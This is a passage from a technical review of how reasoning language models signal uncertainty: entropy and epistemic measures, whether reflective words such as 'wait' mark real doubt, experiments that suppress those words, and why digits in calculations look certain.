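The first row might describe a choice between "Suppose" and "Assume". The second might describe a choice between 408 and 418 as the product of 17 and 24, where each copy is confident but the copies disagree. The averaged predictions have the same entropy in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by comparing the copies.

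One experiment supports separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its aleatoric uncertainty rose clearly while its epistemic uncertainty barely changed. More varied wording would have this effect.

Their case studies include calculations where uncertainty was high. In one problem, two delivery workers earn $9,600 and $7,200, and the task is to find the difference. The model wrote 7,200 − 9,600, and uncertainty spiked at the reversed subtraction and again at the minus sign in the answer. In another, the model left out a seven-year age difference and used 45 where it needed 52, and uncertainty was high at "45". These are a few selected examples, but they show that uncertainty can be high at a wrong number even if most digits are predictable.

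The evidence is mixed on whether the epistemic part identifies bad reasoning better than entropy does. For the same Llama model on MATH-500, total uncertainty summed over all tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for average entropy. But a sum grows with the length of the answer, and wrong answers tended to be longer, so length alone scored 0.76. When averaged over tokens, total uncertainty fell to 0.57, the same as average entropy, and the epistemic part fell to 0.62. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the averaged epistemic part scored 0.66, below average entropy at 0.71.

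The epistemic score did slightly better than the aleatoric score at choosing among many answers to the same question. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, voting among the 10% with the lowest epistemic uncertainty gave 65.3% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for the aleatoric score.

The split also depends on the noise, because it measures the model's ignorance only if the noisy copies resemble versions that different training data could plausibly have produced. Zhang and colleagues found that estimates became unreliable when the noise was too strong, and they list high variance as an unsolved problem. They tested only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and ordinary instruction training, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning traces.

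### Changing the reasoning before a fixed answer

A third kind of test changes the text before a prediction instead of the model's weights. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* to train models on tasks where a program can't check the answer but a good reference answer exists.

The model writes 16 reasoning traces for the same question. After each trace, the researchers insert the reference answer and record the probability the model gives each answer token. They then calculate the standard deviation of each token's probability across the traces. A high standard deviation means the token's probability depends on which reasoning came before it.

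Suppose the reference answer in the theater problem is "There are 402 seats" and "402" is one token. Its probability might be 0.9 after the eight traces that include the shorter front row and 0.1 after the eight that omit it, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. "There" might have a probability of 0.5 after every trace, because "The theater has" would be an equally good opening. Its standard deviation would then be zero, although the entropy at that position is high. The measure therefore excludes uncertainty about wording that doesn't depend on the reasoning.

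After inspecting tens of questions by hand, Xu and colleagues estimate that only about 2–3% of reference-answer tokens vary noticeably in this way, and often under 1% in some data, such as legal contracts. A reader would not always pick out these tokens. In one task, the model had to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper after its authors had moved a section. The tokens that best separated a useful trace from one in which the model gave up were "gives", "existing" and a full stop.

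When these tokens were given extra weight in the training reward, an AI judge preferred the resulting model to the original 57.8% of the time on paragraph revision, compared with 55.1% for the same reward without the extra weight. On medical questions the figures were 54.2% and 53.4%. The variable tokens therefore seem to carry some information about the quality of the reasoning, though the difference on medical questions is small.

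A token's probability can also vary for reasons unrelated to quality. If one trace contains the word "existing", the model may assign that word a higher probability in the answer simply because it has just appeared.

Unlike entropy within a trace, this measure picks out answer tokens that change with the reasoning. Xu and colleagues used both measures in training, updating the model only on the 30–50% of reasoning tokens with the highest entropy. Their method can show that "402" depends on the trace before it, but not which step in the trace made the difference. They tested it on scientific editing, medicine, contracts and finance, so the share of variable tokens may not be as small in competition mathematics.

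## Whether "wait" and other reflective words mark doubt

Reflective words such as "wait" and "maybe" are near the top of several entropy lists, and compressing a model changes its predictions at these words more than at most others. Many researchers take the words as signs of doubt. If that is right, "wait" should follow shaky or mistaken steps more often than sound ones. But a model could also write "wait" because the word was common in the traces it learned from, and then it would be weak evidence about the step before it.

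### Uncertainty before a reflective step

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, measured entropy in the steps just before reflection. They gave 1,319 GSM8K questions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They split its reasoning traces into steps at blank lines and labeled a step as reflective if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". This gave 50,456 pairs of neighboring steps, and the second step was reflective in a third of them.

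Average entropy was 0.734 in steps before a reflective step and 0.599 in steps before any other kind. The highest entropy within a step averaged 2.401 in the first group and 2.028 in the second. These differences are modest compared with the variation among steps. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random step from the first group would have higher average entropy than a random step from the second about 61% of the time, and a higher peak about 64% of the time.

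Even this difference may be partly unrelated to doubt. The comparison pools all the questions, and harder questions probably bring both higher entropy and more reflection. Reflective steps may also come in runs, in which case many of the steps before a reflective step are themselves reflective and contain uncertain words. Comparing similar steps within the same question would address both problems.

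Yan and colleagues also averaged the network's internal activity at the first token of reflective steps, did the same for other steps, and called the difference the reflection direction. They then measured how far the model's state at the end of its reasoning pointed in that direction, and trained a simple classifier to predict from that measurement whether the answer was right. The classifier's AUROC was 0.85 for a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.77 for the Llama model, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for a classifier that used only the last layer's output. For QwQ-32B, both classifiers were close to chance, at about 0.56.

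The reflection direction therefore carries some information about correctness in two of the three models. Its advantage may come partly from using every layer instead of one. These readings come from the end of the reasoning, so they can't show whether the model was uncertain at any particular "Wait".

### Peaks of information about the answer

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, give a different reason to take these words seriously. They estimated the mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another, between the model's internal state at each token and its internal state when it reads the correct solution. Their estimate measures whether examples that are close together in one set of states are also close together in the other.

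Most values stayed low and steady, but a few jumped. The researchers counted a value as a peak if it exceeded the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, a standard rule for outliers. In six reasoning models, between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens were peaks. In a bell curve, about 0.35% of values would be that high, so the lowest figure is not much above what ordinary variation would produce.

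When the researchers converted the internal states at the peaks into their most likely next tokens, the most frequent results included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which they call "thinking tokens". The peaks were weaker in models without reasoning training, although for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, peak strength rose only from 2.55 before that training to 2.60 after it.

There are several reasons for caution about these results. The traces averaged between 490 and 512 tokens, and exactly 512 for one model, so the analysis seems to have covered only the opening of each trace. A reasoning model is likely to write "Okay, so" or "Hmm" there. The list also shows how often each word occurs at peaks but not how often it occurs elsewhere. And the correct solution includes the worked steps as well as the final answer, so a peak might partly reflect a resemblance to how solutions are written.

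A real peak would mean that the model's state just before it writes "Wait" is unusually informative about the right solution. That could happen when the model detects a mistake, but also when it has just found the answer and is about to check it, so even if the peak is real, it doesn't establish doubt.

### What happens inside the network before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal causes of "wait" in the same distilled Llama model. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity of two related models into recurring patterns called features. Of 32,768 features, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" just before it appeared and the 50 that most lowered it.

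The features that raised it were mostly active in passages where the model backtracked. When the researchers amplified them, the model often just repeated "wait" over and over. Their best guess is that these features produce the word itself, but they could not tell whether the features also trigger a particular kind of reasoning.

The features that lowered the probability of "wait" were more varied, and were active where the model started again, wrapped up or expressed uncertainty. Amplifying one of them made the model repeat that it didn't know. So at least some of the activity behind expressions of uncertainty makes "wait" less likely. These demonstrations all used one prompt, which asked for three primes that add up to 100, so other problems could give different results.

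Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, followed the build-up to "Wait" layer by layer. They applied the network's final decoding step to its intermediate layers, which shows what words each layer would favor if it were the last. In DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has 28 layers, they found three stages:

- Layers 8 to 15 distinguished prompts that asked for detailed reasoning from prompts that asked for concise reasoning.
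- Layers 16 to 21 favored turning words such as "but" and summing-up words such as "so".
- "Wait" became likely only in layers 22 to 27.

Adding "Be concise" to the prompt shifted the first stage, moved probability from turning words to summing-up words and made "Wait" less likely. "Be detailed" did the opposite. Neither instruction changes how hard the problem is, so the use of "Wait" depends partly on how thorough the model is told to be. It also varies between models. On the same 200 GSM8K problems, the distilled model wrote "Wait" 535 times and Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote it 1,553 times. Differences in training are a likely explanation.

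*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compares the entropy of a prediction with the entropy of the model's attention, which is low when the model draws on only a few earlier tokens. "Wait" and "Maybe" tended to combine uncertain predictions with concentrated attention. We would expect this if the model were looking back at a specific step that might need correcting, but it could also happen if the model had learned to write "Wait" after certain fixed cues.

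### The case for habit

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, argue that reflective words often trap a model in pointless checking. They studied 6,023 responses from DeepSeek's smallest distilled model (1.5 billion parameters). In the 100 responses with the most "wait" tokens, the word appeared 492 times, and the model gave it an average probability of 0.88. With a probability that high, "wait" does not seem to mark a point where the model is deciding whether to reconsider.

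They also inserted a "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. One "wait" thus seems to make another more likely, whether or not the working contains an error.

A hundredfold rise can still leave a small probability. If the chance of "wait" was 1 in 100,000 at each position, it would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of another "wait" within 20 positions would be about 2%. If it started at 1 in 10,000, the chance within 20 positions would be about 18%. The starting values were probably very low, because the researchers chose responses in which the word never appeared. Inserting other words, such as "so", would show how much of the rise is specific to "wait".

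The sample for the 0.88 figure is a bigger problem. It comes from the traces with the most "wait" tokens, where a repetitive habit would be strongest, so the average may be much lower in other traces. The counts are also hard to reconcile. Ding and colleagues report an average of 106 thinking tokens per response, 37% of them "wait", which suggests about 39 uses in an ordinary response. Yet the 492 places work out to only about five for each of the 100 responses with the most uses, so they may be a smaller selection than the description implies.

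Small models may also use reflective words differently from large ones. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait" 75% more often than the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, and "Perhaps" 235% more often. They also found that both words were more common on harder problem sets, and take this as evidence that the words reflect real uncertainty. However, these are total counts, and longer traces can contain more of every word.

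The same study also has evidence of habit. The researchers trained Qwen base models on 800 traces in which "Wait" appeared 77 times per response on average and "perhaps" was fairly rare. The trained models wrote more reflective words when problems were harder for them, but they relied mainly on "Wait" and showed no marked increase in "perhaps". Difficulty may therefore influence how often a model uses reflective words, while the training text influences which ones it uses.

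### A likely word at an uncertain position

The average of 0.88 seems to conflict with the lists that rank "wait" among the most uncertain words, but both can be true. Suppose the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.88 and one other token the remaining 0.12. The entropy is

−(0.88 ln 0.88 + 0.12 ln 0.12) ≈ 0.37 nats.

This is the lowest possible value, because dividing the 0.12 among more tokens can only raise it. It is far above the entropy of a typical token in Qwen3-8B, where half of all positions were below 0.01 nats.

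The position may belong to the top fifth by entropy. If *n* tokens share the remaining 0.12 of probability equally, the entropy is about 0.37 + 0.12 ln *n*. With 12 tokens it is just under the cut-off of 0.672 nats that Wang and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B, and with 13 it is just over. In Qwen3-14B, where the top fifth began at 0.49 nats, three tokens would be enough to put the position in that group. Classifying the positions that Ding and colleagues studied this way would require the cut-off for their 1.5-billion-parameter model.

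The calculation also applies only to a single position, whereas 0.88 is an average over 492 positions. Suppose "wait" had a probability of 0.99 at four fifths of them and 0.44 at the rest, which averages 0.88. The entropy would be at most about 0.18 nats where the probability was 0.99 and at least 0.69 nats where it was 0.44. Most uses of "wait" would then be nearly automatic, but the model would have had real alternatives at a fifth of the positions.

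Averaging a word's probability over the places where the model wrote it also favors places where the word was likely. If "wait" has a probability of 0.95 at 100 positions and 0.05 at 1,000 others, the model will write it about 95 times in the first group and 50 times in the second. The average probability where it appears is 0.64, while the average over all 1,100 positions is 0.13.

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by looking at every paragraph break, whichever word came next. In DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, the average probability of "Wait" after a break was 15.4% in traces with right answers and 25.8% in traces with wrong ones. These averages could still fit with the 0.88, because if the model gave "Wait" a probability of 0.88 at one break in five and almost zero at the others, the average would be about 18%.

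The higher figure in wrong traces supports the link with doubt, but the study pools MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA, and harder questions could produce both more wrong answers and more uses of "Wait". The pattern also varies between models. In QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" showed the largest difference, at 7.8% in right traces and 17.8% in wrong ones.

### "Wait" before and after the answer

If "Wait" marks doubt about the answer, it should become less common once the model has found one. To test this, Hwang and colleagues cut traces off at successive points and had the model answer immediately. The probability of the correct answer often rose suddenly. They placed the jump where the average probability over the next four measurements most exceeded the average over the previous four.

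They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". After a "rethink", the model typically revised or extended its reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually". After a "recall", it typically double-checked an answer it already had. The labels depend only on position, so a "wait" labeled "rethink" may not have led the model to reconsider anything.

The researchers compared the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which started from a similar Qwen model but was trained on about 1,000 reasoning traces. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits", but a rethink "wait" from the distilled model was about four times as likely as one from s1.1 to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. A model can evidently learn to write "wait" from a few examples without learning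 when it is useful. The researchers describe their results as correlations because they did not change individual uses of the word.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares the text before and after the point where a model commits to its answer, using three other models, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. It counts reflective markers only when they appear in the first three words of a sentence, to leave out incidental uses. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after commitment, and no marker became consistently more or less frequent. These models therefore keep using reflective words at a similar rate after they have settled on an answer.

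*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) includes a trace in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote "wait" 17 times on one problem. The first two uses led to productive checks, including a return to the wording of the problem. The twelfth reopened a step the model had already confirmed, and about 700 tokens of fruitless work followed. This is only one trace, so the pattern may not be typical.

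A check after the answer could still express doubt. A person who is fairly sure the answer is 402 seats may still go over the sum again. But in that case "Wait" marks a decision to check, which depends on how careful the model is as well as how uncertain it is.

### Changes of course and accuracy

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted a trace only if the model dropped one strategy and took up another, a stricter test than the presence of a reflective word. They first filtered for cues such as "wait", then used GPT-4o to judge whether the strategy had really changed. They studied more than a million traces from Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which they trained with reinforcement learning. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle.

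Only 6.31% of traces contained such a shift. In the smallest model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, and traces without one 16.44%. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. After adjustment for the problem and the sampling temperature, accuracy was an estimated 8 points lower in traces with a shift.

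Changing course may not have caused the failures. A model may change course because its first attempt is going badly, just as people may see a doctor because they are already ill. Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but some attempts still start worse than others.

The link between entropy and shifts differed between tasks. When a trace's average entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a shift were about twice as high in crosswords and 19% higher in Rush Hour, but 42% lower in mathematics. With all three tasks combined, the relationship was weak and could have been due to chance.

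A difference in measurement may explain why the mathematics result seems to contradict *ReflCtrl*. Yan and colleagues measured entropy in the step just before a reflective phrase. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ignored reflective phrases that led to no change of strategy and averaged entropy over the whole trace, so a brief spike before a change of strategy would have little effect on their measure. They suggest that high entropy in mathematics often comes from rambling exploration without a clear change of strategy.

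Shifts did not reliably help when the model was uncertain. Among the 20% of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, accuracy was still 7.4 points lower with a shift than without one, compared with 22.9 points lower among the rest. After adjusting for the problem and other factors, the researchers found no clear effect of shifts in the high-entropy group.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. The researchers ran each problem a second time with an added message that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gains were larger where the first attempt had high entropy. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Repeating the test with a neutral message would show how much of this gain came from the call to reconsider.

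### Suppressing reflective words

If reflective words do necessary work, a model should lose accuracy when it can't write them. Experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced NoWait, a method that makes it almost impossible for a model to write certain words. These include "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check", as well as "but", "now" and "any". On AIME 2025, NoWait made QwQ-32B's traces 31% shorter, and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. That rise means little, because the test had only 150 attempts (30 problems, five times each), and random variation alone could easily change the result by a few points.

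The table compares this result with others.

| Study | Model | What the researchers suppressed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Eight reflective words and phrases | Almost none on MATH-500 |
| Yan and colleagues | QwQ-32B | The internal reflection direction | −0.3 points on MATH-500 |
| Yan and colleagues | Distilled Llama, 8 billion | The internal reflection direction | −3.8 points on MATH-500 |
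| Wang, Feng and colleagues | QwQ-32B | The NoWait list | +1.3 points on AIME 2025 |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues | Distilled Qwen3, 4 to 14 billion | The NoWait list | Losses of more than 12 points on AIME 2025 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If" | −3.7 points over three problem sets |
| Kim and colleagues | Distilled Qwen, 14 and 32 billion | Nine reflective words | A drop of about 10% |

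Qian and colleagues also found that performance dropped clearly when they blocked the words from their information peaks, but little or not at all when they blocked the same number of other tokens.

Training may explain some of the differences. Wang, Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, performed well without the reflective words, while smaller models trained on another model's traces did not. They suggest that the smaller models depend more on the structure of those traces. But the models also differ in size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size. Difficulty matters too, because on an easier contest the smaller models' performance dropped about as little as the large one's.

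An unchanged score can also result from two opposite effects that cancel out. Ding and colleagues attribute 86% of the small model's failures to excessive reflection or to running out of space before the answer. Suppressing reflective words cut that share to 37%. Shorter traces therefore corrected some answers, but overall accuracy barely moved, so the model probably got others wrong that a check would have caught. The penalty on compressed models had a similar effect.

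Some of the accuracy losses may also have little to do with reflection. When Hwang and colleagues suppressed the words that were more likely in QwQ-32B's wrong traces, accuracy fell by 4.6 points. The suppressed words included "This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively", but not "Wait". Blocking common sentence openings may simply force the model into awkward wording.

A model can still check its work when these words are removed. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B under NoWait still tested its solution in both original equations, but only once instead of repeatedly. Kim and colleagues saw models replace "Wait, let me check" with "But hold on, let me" and "Maybe" with "It's possible that". A model that keeps its accuracy without "wait" may therefore still rely on reflection.

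### Whether voicing doubt can help

Kim and colleagues argue that expressing uncertainty is useful in itself. A model can move away from the right answer through steps that each look sensible, so no contradiction prompts a correction. Once it has written "Is that correct?", its later predictions depend on those words, and it becomes more likely to check its work.

They tested this on wrong solutions from two Qwen3 base models, which rarely re-examine their own work. They cut each solution off at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and let the model continue, either directly or after a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" None of the phrases identified the error. The models corrected about 15% of the failed solutions when given a phrase, and almost none of those cut at 90% when continuing without one.

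This is good evidence that expressing doubt can change the outcome. But the researchers inserted doubt only into solutions they already knew were wrong. A model normally has to generate expressions of doubt without being told whether its solution is wrong, and the same phrase might spoil a correct one.

When reasoning models expressed doubt without an obvious error to prompt it, they were usually on the right track. GPT-5 judged 80 responses from each of four models and found that the model was on a wrong path in 24.4% of cases on average, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. These figures need to be compared with how often the models were on a wrong path in general. If they were on a wrong path at 10% of all points, doubt would be more than twice as common there as chance would predict, but if they were on one at 25% of points, doubt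 wouldn't help identify mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also trained models to stop voicing doubt. Each model learned from 800 of its own correct solutions, written under an instruction to express no uncertainty. On AIME 2024, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 50.0% to 30.0%. But the training may also have taught the models to stop too early, because problems that a model can solve without voicing doubt are probably easier and their solutions shorter.

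The researchers support their argument with a proof that occasional voiced doubt eventually leads a model to the answer. Let H be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer and η the level at which it counts as settled. If the model voices doubt with a probability of at least ρ at each step, and each doubt removes at least δ of the uncertainty, the expected number of steps to reach η is at most (H − η)/(ρδ). With H = 2 nats, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 190 steps. The result depends on the assumption that each doubt removes some uncertainty, which is the point in dispute.

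The model predicts "Wait" from text it already has, so the word can't add information about the correct answer that the earlier text lacked. It can only help the model make better use of the information already there, as a person may find a mistake just because someone asks them to look again.

The text after a reflective word may therefore matter more than the word. Kim and colleagues repeated the mutual-information measurement on an AIME problem about the smallest sphere that can hold certain boxes. In a model that recovered from an early mistake, the estimate stayed high around sentences such as "Wait, let me check" but did not rise at a "Hmm" after which the model did not evaluate its work. The result comes from a single problem, and the estimate has the same weaknesses as in the original study. Still, it suggests that researchers should measure the checks that follow reflective words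 separately from the words.

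## Whether calculation steps are uncertain

The checks that follow a "Wait" are often calculations, where most people would expect a solver to slow down. "Calculation" can refer to a word that announces the operation, such as "multiply" or "compute", the symbols that set it up, or the digits of the result. In the theater example, the model wrote "Then there are 17 × 24 = 408 seats." This sentence has no announcing word, but it has the setup, "17 × 24 =", and the result, "408". The model's predictions behave differently at the announcing word, the symbols and the digits.

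### How certain digits are on average

Zhou and colleagues sorted 6.6 billion tokens by the characters they contain. The tokens came from 660,480 responses by five reasoning models to questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. They counted any token containing a digit as a digit token, operators and variables as symbols, punctuation and spacing as formatting, and most other tokens as word-like. The table shows each kind's average entropy in nats.

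| Model | Word-like | Formatting | Symbols | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.464 | 0.218 | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.477 | 0.232 | 0.159 | 0.028 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.573 | 0.207 | 0.127 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4-26B-A4B | 0.272 | 0.106 | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.889 | 0.426 | 0.301 | 0.109 |
| Average | 0.535 | 0.238 | 0.163 | 0.047 |

The order is the same in every model. Digits, symbols and formatting were also more certain than word-like tokens on the other three measures (maximum probability, logit gap and self-certainty) in every model and question set.

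Digits made up 15% of the tokens but contributed only about 2% of the total entropy, by a rough estimate, while word-like tokens contributed about 70%. The estimate multiplies average entropy by token counts, and it is rough because the averages give each model and question set equal weight. These shares support the claim that most of a trace's uncertainty is in its words, although "word-like" tokens include ordinary words such as "seats" as well as words like "wait".

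A digit is about as predictable as the ending of a word. In words of two tokens, entropy averaged 0.447 nats at the first token and 0.050 at the second. In words of three tokens, it averaged 0.545, 0.083 and 0.034. In words of four tokens, though, entropy was slightly higher at the last token than at the third.

The end of a word can be predicted from its spelling, but the last digit of 408 has to be calculated. The average entropy for digits can't show how well the models did the arithmetic, because Zhou and colleagues classified tokens by their characters and not by their role. The "24" copied from the question, the "2" in x² and the number of a list item all count as digits, as does "408". If 49 digits in 50 had an entropy of 0.01 nats and the fiftieth had 1.9, equivalent to an even choice among more than six digits, the average would still be about 0.047.

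The certainty of these tokens still carries information about difficulty. When the researchers gave the four kinds of token equal weight, which raised the influence of digits and symbols, the average logit gap ranked questions by difficulty better in all five models. For Qwen3-8B, the chance of ranking two questions in the right order rose from 0.767 to 0.807.

### The words and symbols before the result

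In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted tokens into groups, including "compute" and "strategy". Compute tokens consist only of digits, operators and a few punctuation marks. Strategy tokens come from a fixed list that includes "suppose" and "therefore", but also words that announce a calculation, such as "multiply", "divide", "factor" and "simplify".

Dong and colleagues report entropy only for strategy words, which averaged 0.971 nats in Qwen3-8B. That is about twice the average that Zhou and colleagues found for word-like tokens in the same model, but the studies used different problems and calculated entropy differently. To compare strategy and compute tokens, Dong and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions were from those of a larger "teacher" model, Qwen3-32B. Two models' predictions can be close when both have high entropy, or far apart when both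 have low entropy, so this comparison can't show that compute tokens are more certain.

The entropy of strategy words also depends heavily on training. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the larger model's solutions, the average fell from 0.971 to 0.242 nats. The trained model was more certain at these words when its answers were wrong, with an average of 0.202 nats in wrong responses and 0.820 in correct ones. Long responses contribute more positions to these averages, so repetitive passages in long wrong responses may explain some of the gap.

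*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* splits the tokens in each response at their median entropy. "Divide", "minus" and "equation" are prominent below the median, while "frac" and "sqrt", the commands that typeset fractions and square roots, are prominent above it. The result for "frac" and "sqrt" seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that parts of mathematical expressions are among the most certain tokens.

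Much of the conflict comes from the cut-off. Half of the positions that Wang and colleagues measured had an entropy of about 0.01 nats or less, so in a similar trace a token at 0.05 nats would be above the median but far below the top fifth. Commands such as "frac" also open an expression, where the model has several options. After "x =", it may continue with a fraction, a root, a bracket or a plain number, and it can write one half as a fraction, as 1/2 or as 0.5. Once it has opened a fraction, the notation requires a bracket next, so "frac" is like the first token of a word. The same group of tokens includes "left" and "right", which adjust the size of brackets, so some of these choices are purely typographical.

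The evidence on words that announce a calculation is also mixed. "Compute" and "sum" were among the tokens that compression disturbed most. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a training method that acts on selected tokens often picked "sum", "product" and "equation", but this list comes from only eight problems with 16 responses each. These words can also name a quantity, as in "the sum of the roots", without announcing an operation. After "Next, we", the words "compute", "note" and "factor" may all be plausible, but in "To isolate x, divide both sides by 3", the opening words already make "divide" likely.

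### Why digits can look certain

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* suggests that digits have low entropy because there are few possible digits. But if all ten were equally likely, entropy would reach its maximum of 2.30 nats, over four times the average for word-like tokens, so something else must usually narrow the ten options to one.

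The earlier text often makes the digits in a calculation easy to predict. When multiplying 17 by 24, a model can copy both numbers from the question, and if it checks the product later, "408" is already in the trace. Written working also makes new digits easier to predict. After "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", the model only has to add 340 and 68.

If the text doesn't contain the result, the network must compute it in its layers before it writes the first digit. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that later layers contain information about this calculation. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether a calculation in the working was right. The probes did no better than chance up to about layer 15, then their accuracy rose sharply and settled between 80% and 90%. Probes trained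 on isolated arithmetic questions also reached up to 85% accuracy on GSM8K word problems.

The network can therefore contain signs of a mistake that may not show up in the output probabilities. For example, a probe could detect an error at a digit that the model predicts with near certainty. Testing probes and entropy on the same calculations would show how much of this information is missing from entropy.

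Digits can be important even when their entropy is low. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* tested ways of shortening a trace by keeping only some of its tokens. On MATH-500, keeping numbers worked best, even when the trace became extremely short. Keeping other low-entropy tokens worked worse than keeping random tokens. This result holds for one of the paper's two ways of preparing the shortened traces. In the other, keeping only numbers worked worse than keeping low-entropy tokens of all kinds.

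### A product written from left to right

As a made-up example, suppose a model has to write 347 × 286 = 99,242 directly, one digit per token. A person working on paper would start on the right with 7 × 6 = 42, write the 2 and carry the 4, but the model has to start on the left. The table lists the digits in the order the model writes them.

| Digit | Products in its column | Carry from the right | Column total |
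|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (ten thousands) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 (thousands) | 3 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 32 | 7 | 39 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 + 7 × 2 = 64 | 8 | 72 |
| 4 (tens) | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 |
| 2 (units) | 7 × 6 = 42 | None | 42 |

Each carry comes from the row below, which the model has not yet written. The first 9 depends on the carry of 3, which depends on the 7, which depends on the 8, which depends on the 4. If the carry into the thousands were 8 instead of 7, the total there would be 40, and the answer would start with 1 instead of 9. Rounding gives the same wrong first digit, because 350 × 290 is 101,500.

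Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.7 and "9" a probability of 0.3. It will probably write the wrong digit, and it can't correct the error in the rest of the answer. Yet the entropy is only 0.61 nats, below the 0.672 cutoff for the highest-entropy fifth of tokens in the Qwen3-8B traces studied by Wang and colleagues. If the model relied on rounding and gave "1" a probability of 0.98, the entropy would be about 0.1 nats.

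Writing out the partial products makes the first digit much easier. The model still has to anticipate carries when it adds 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082, but none is larger than 1. Reasoning models can break up products this way, which may be another reason why their digits look certain.

### Where arithmetic goes wrong

Two studies from 2024 tested earlier models on arithmetic of this kind. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) had Llama 2 and Mistral models multiply numbers without writing out intermediate steps. They switched off random parts of the network on repeated runs and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct digit.

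On products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. With the column method, the last digit would be easier, because it needs just one small multiplication. The researchers think the models find the first digit by rounding. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, for example, rounding to 600 × 400 = 240,000 gives the right first digit. Rounding can't work in every case, because the first digit sometimes depends on the whole product. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856, while 317 × 317 is 100,489.

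When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits, the average probability of the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43, although the last digit doesn't depend on them. Some of the original uncertainty may have been about the answer's length. In the 592 × 392 example, the most common prediction at the last position was the end of the text. Each average also covers only ten problems.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found that errors in addition depended on how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-3.5 read and wrote numbers in groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. When a sum had more digits than either number being added, its groups did not line up with theirs, and GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time. In nearly all its wrong answers to these problems, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

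When commas forced the model to group digits from the right, accuracy on the study's main set of problems rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Carries make sums harder for people, but the number of carries had no clear effect on the model's accuracy. Of 81 other errors the researchers examined across both groupings, 77 were off by one, nearly all in the last digit of a token. That digit receives any carry from the next token, which the model has not yet written.

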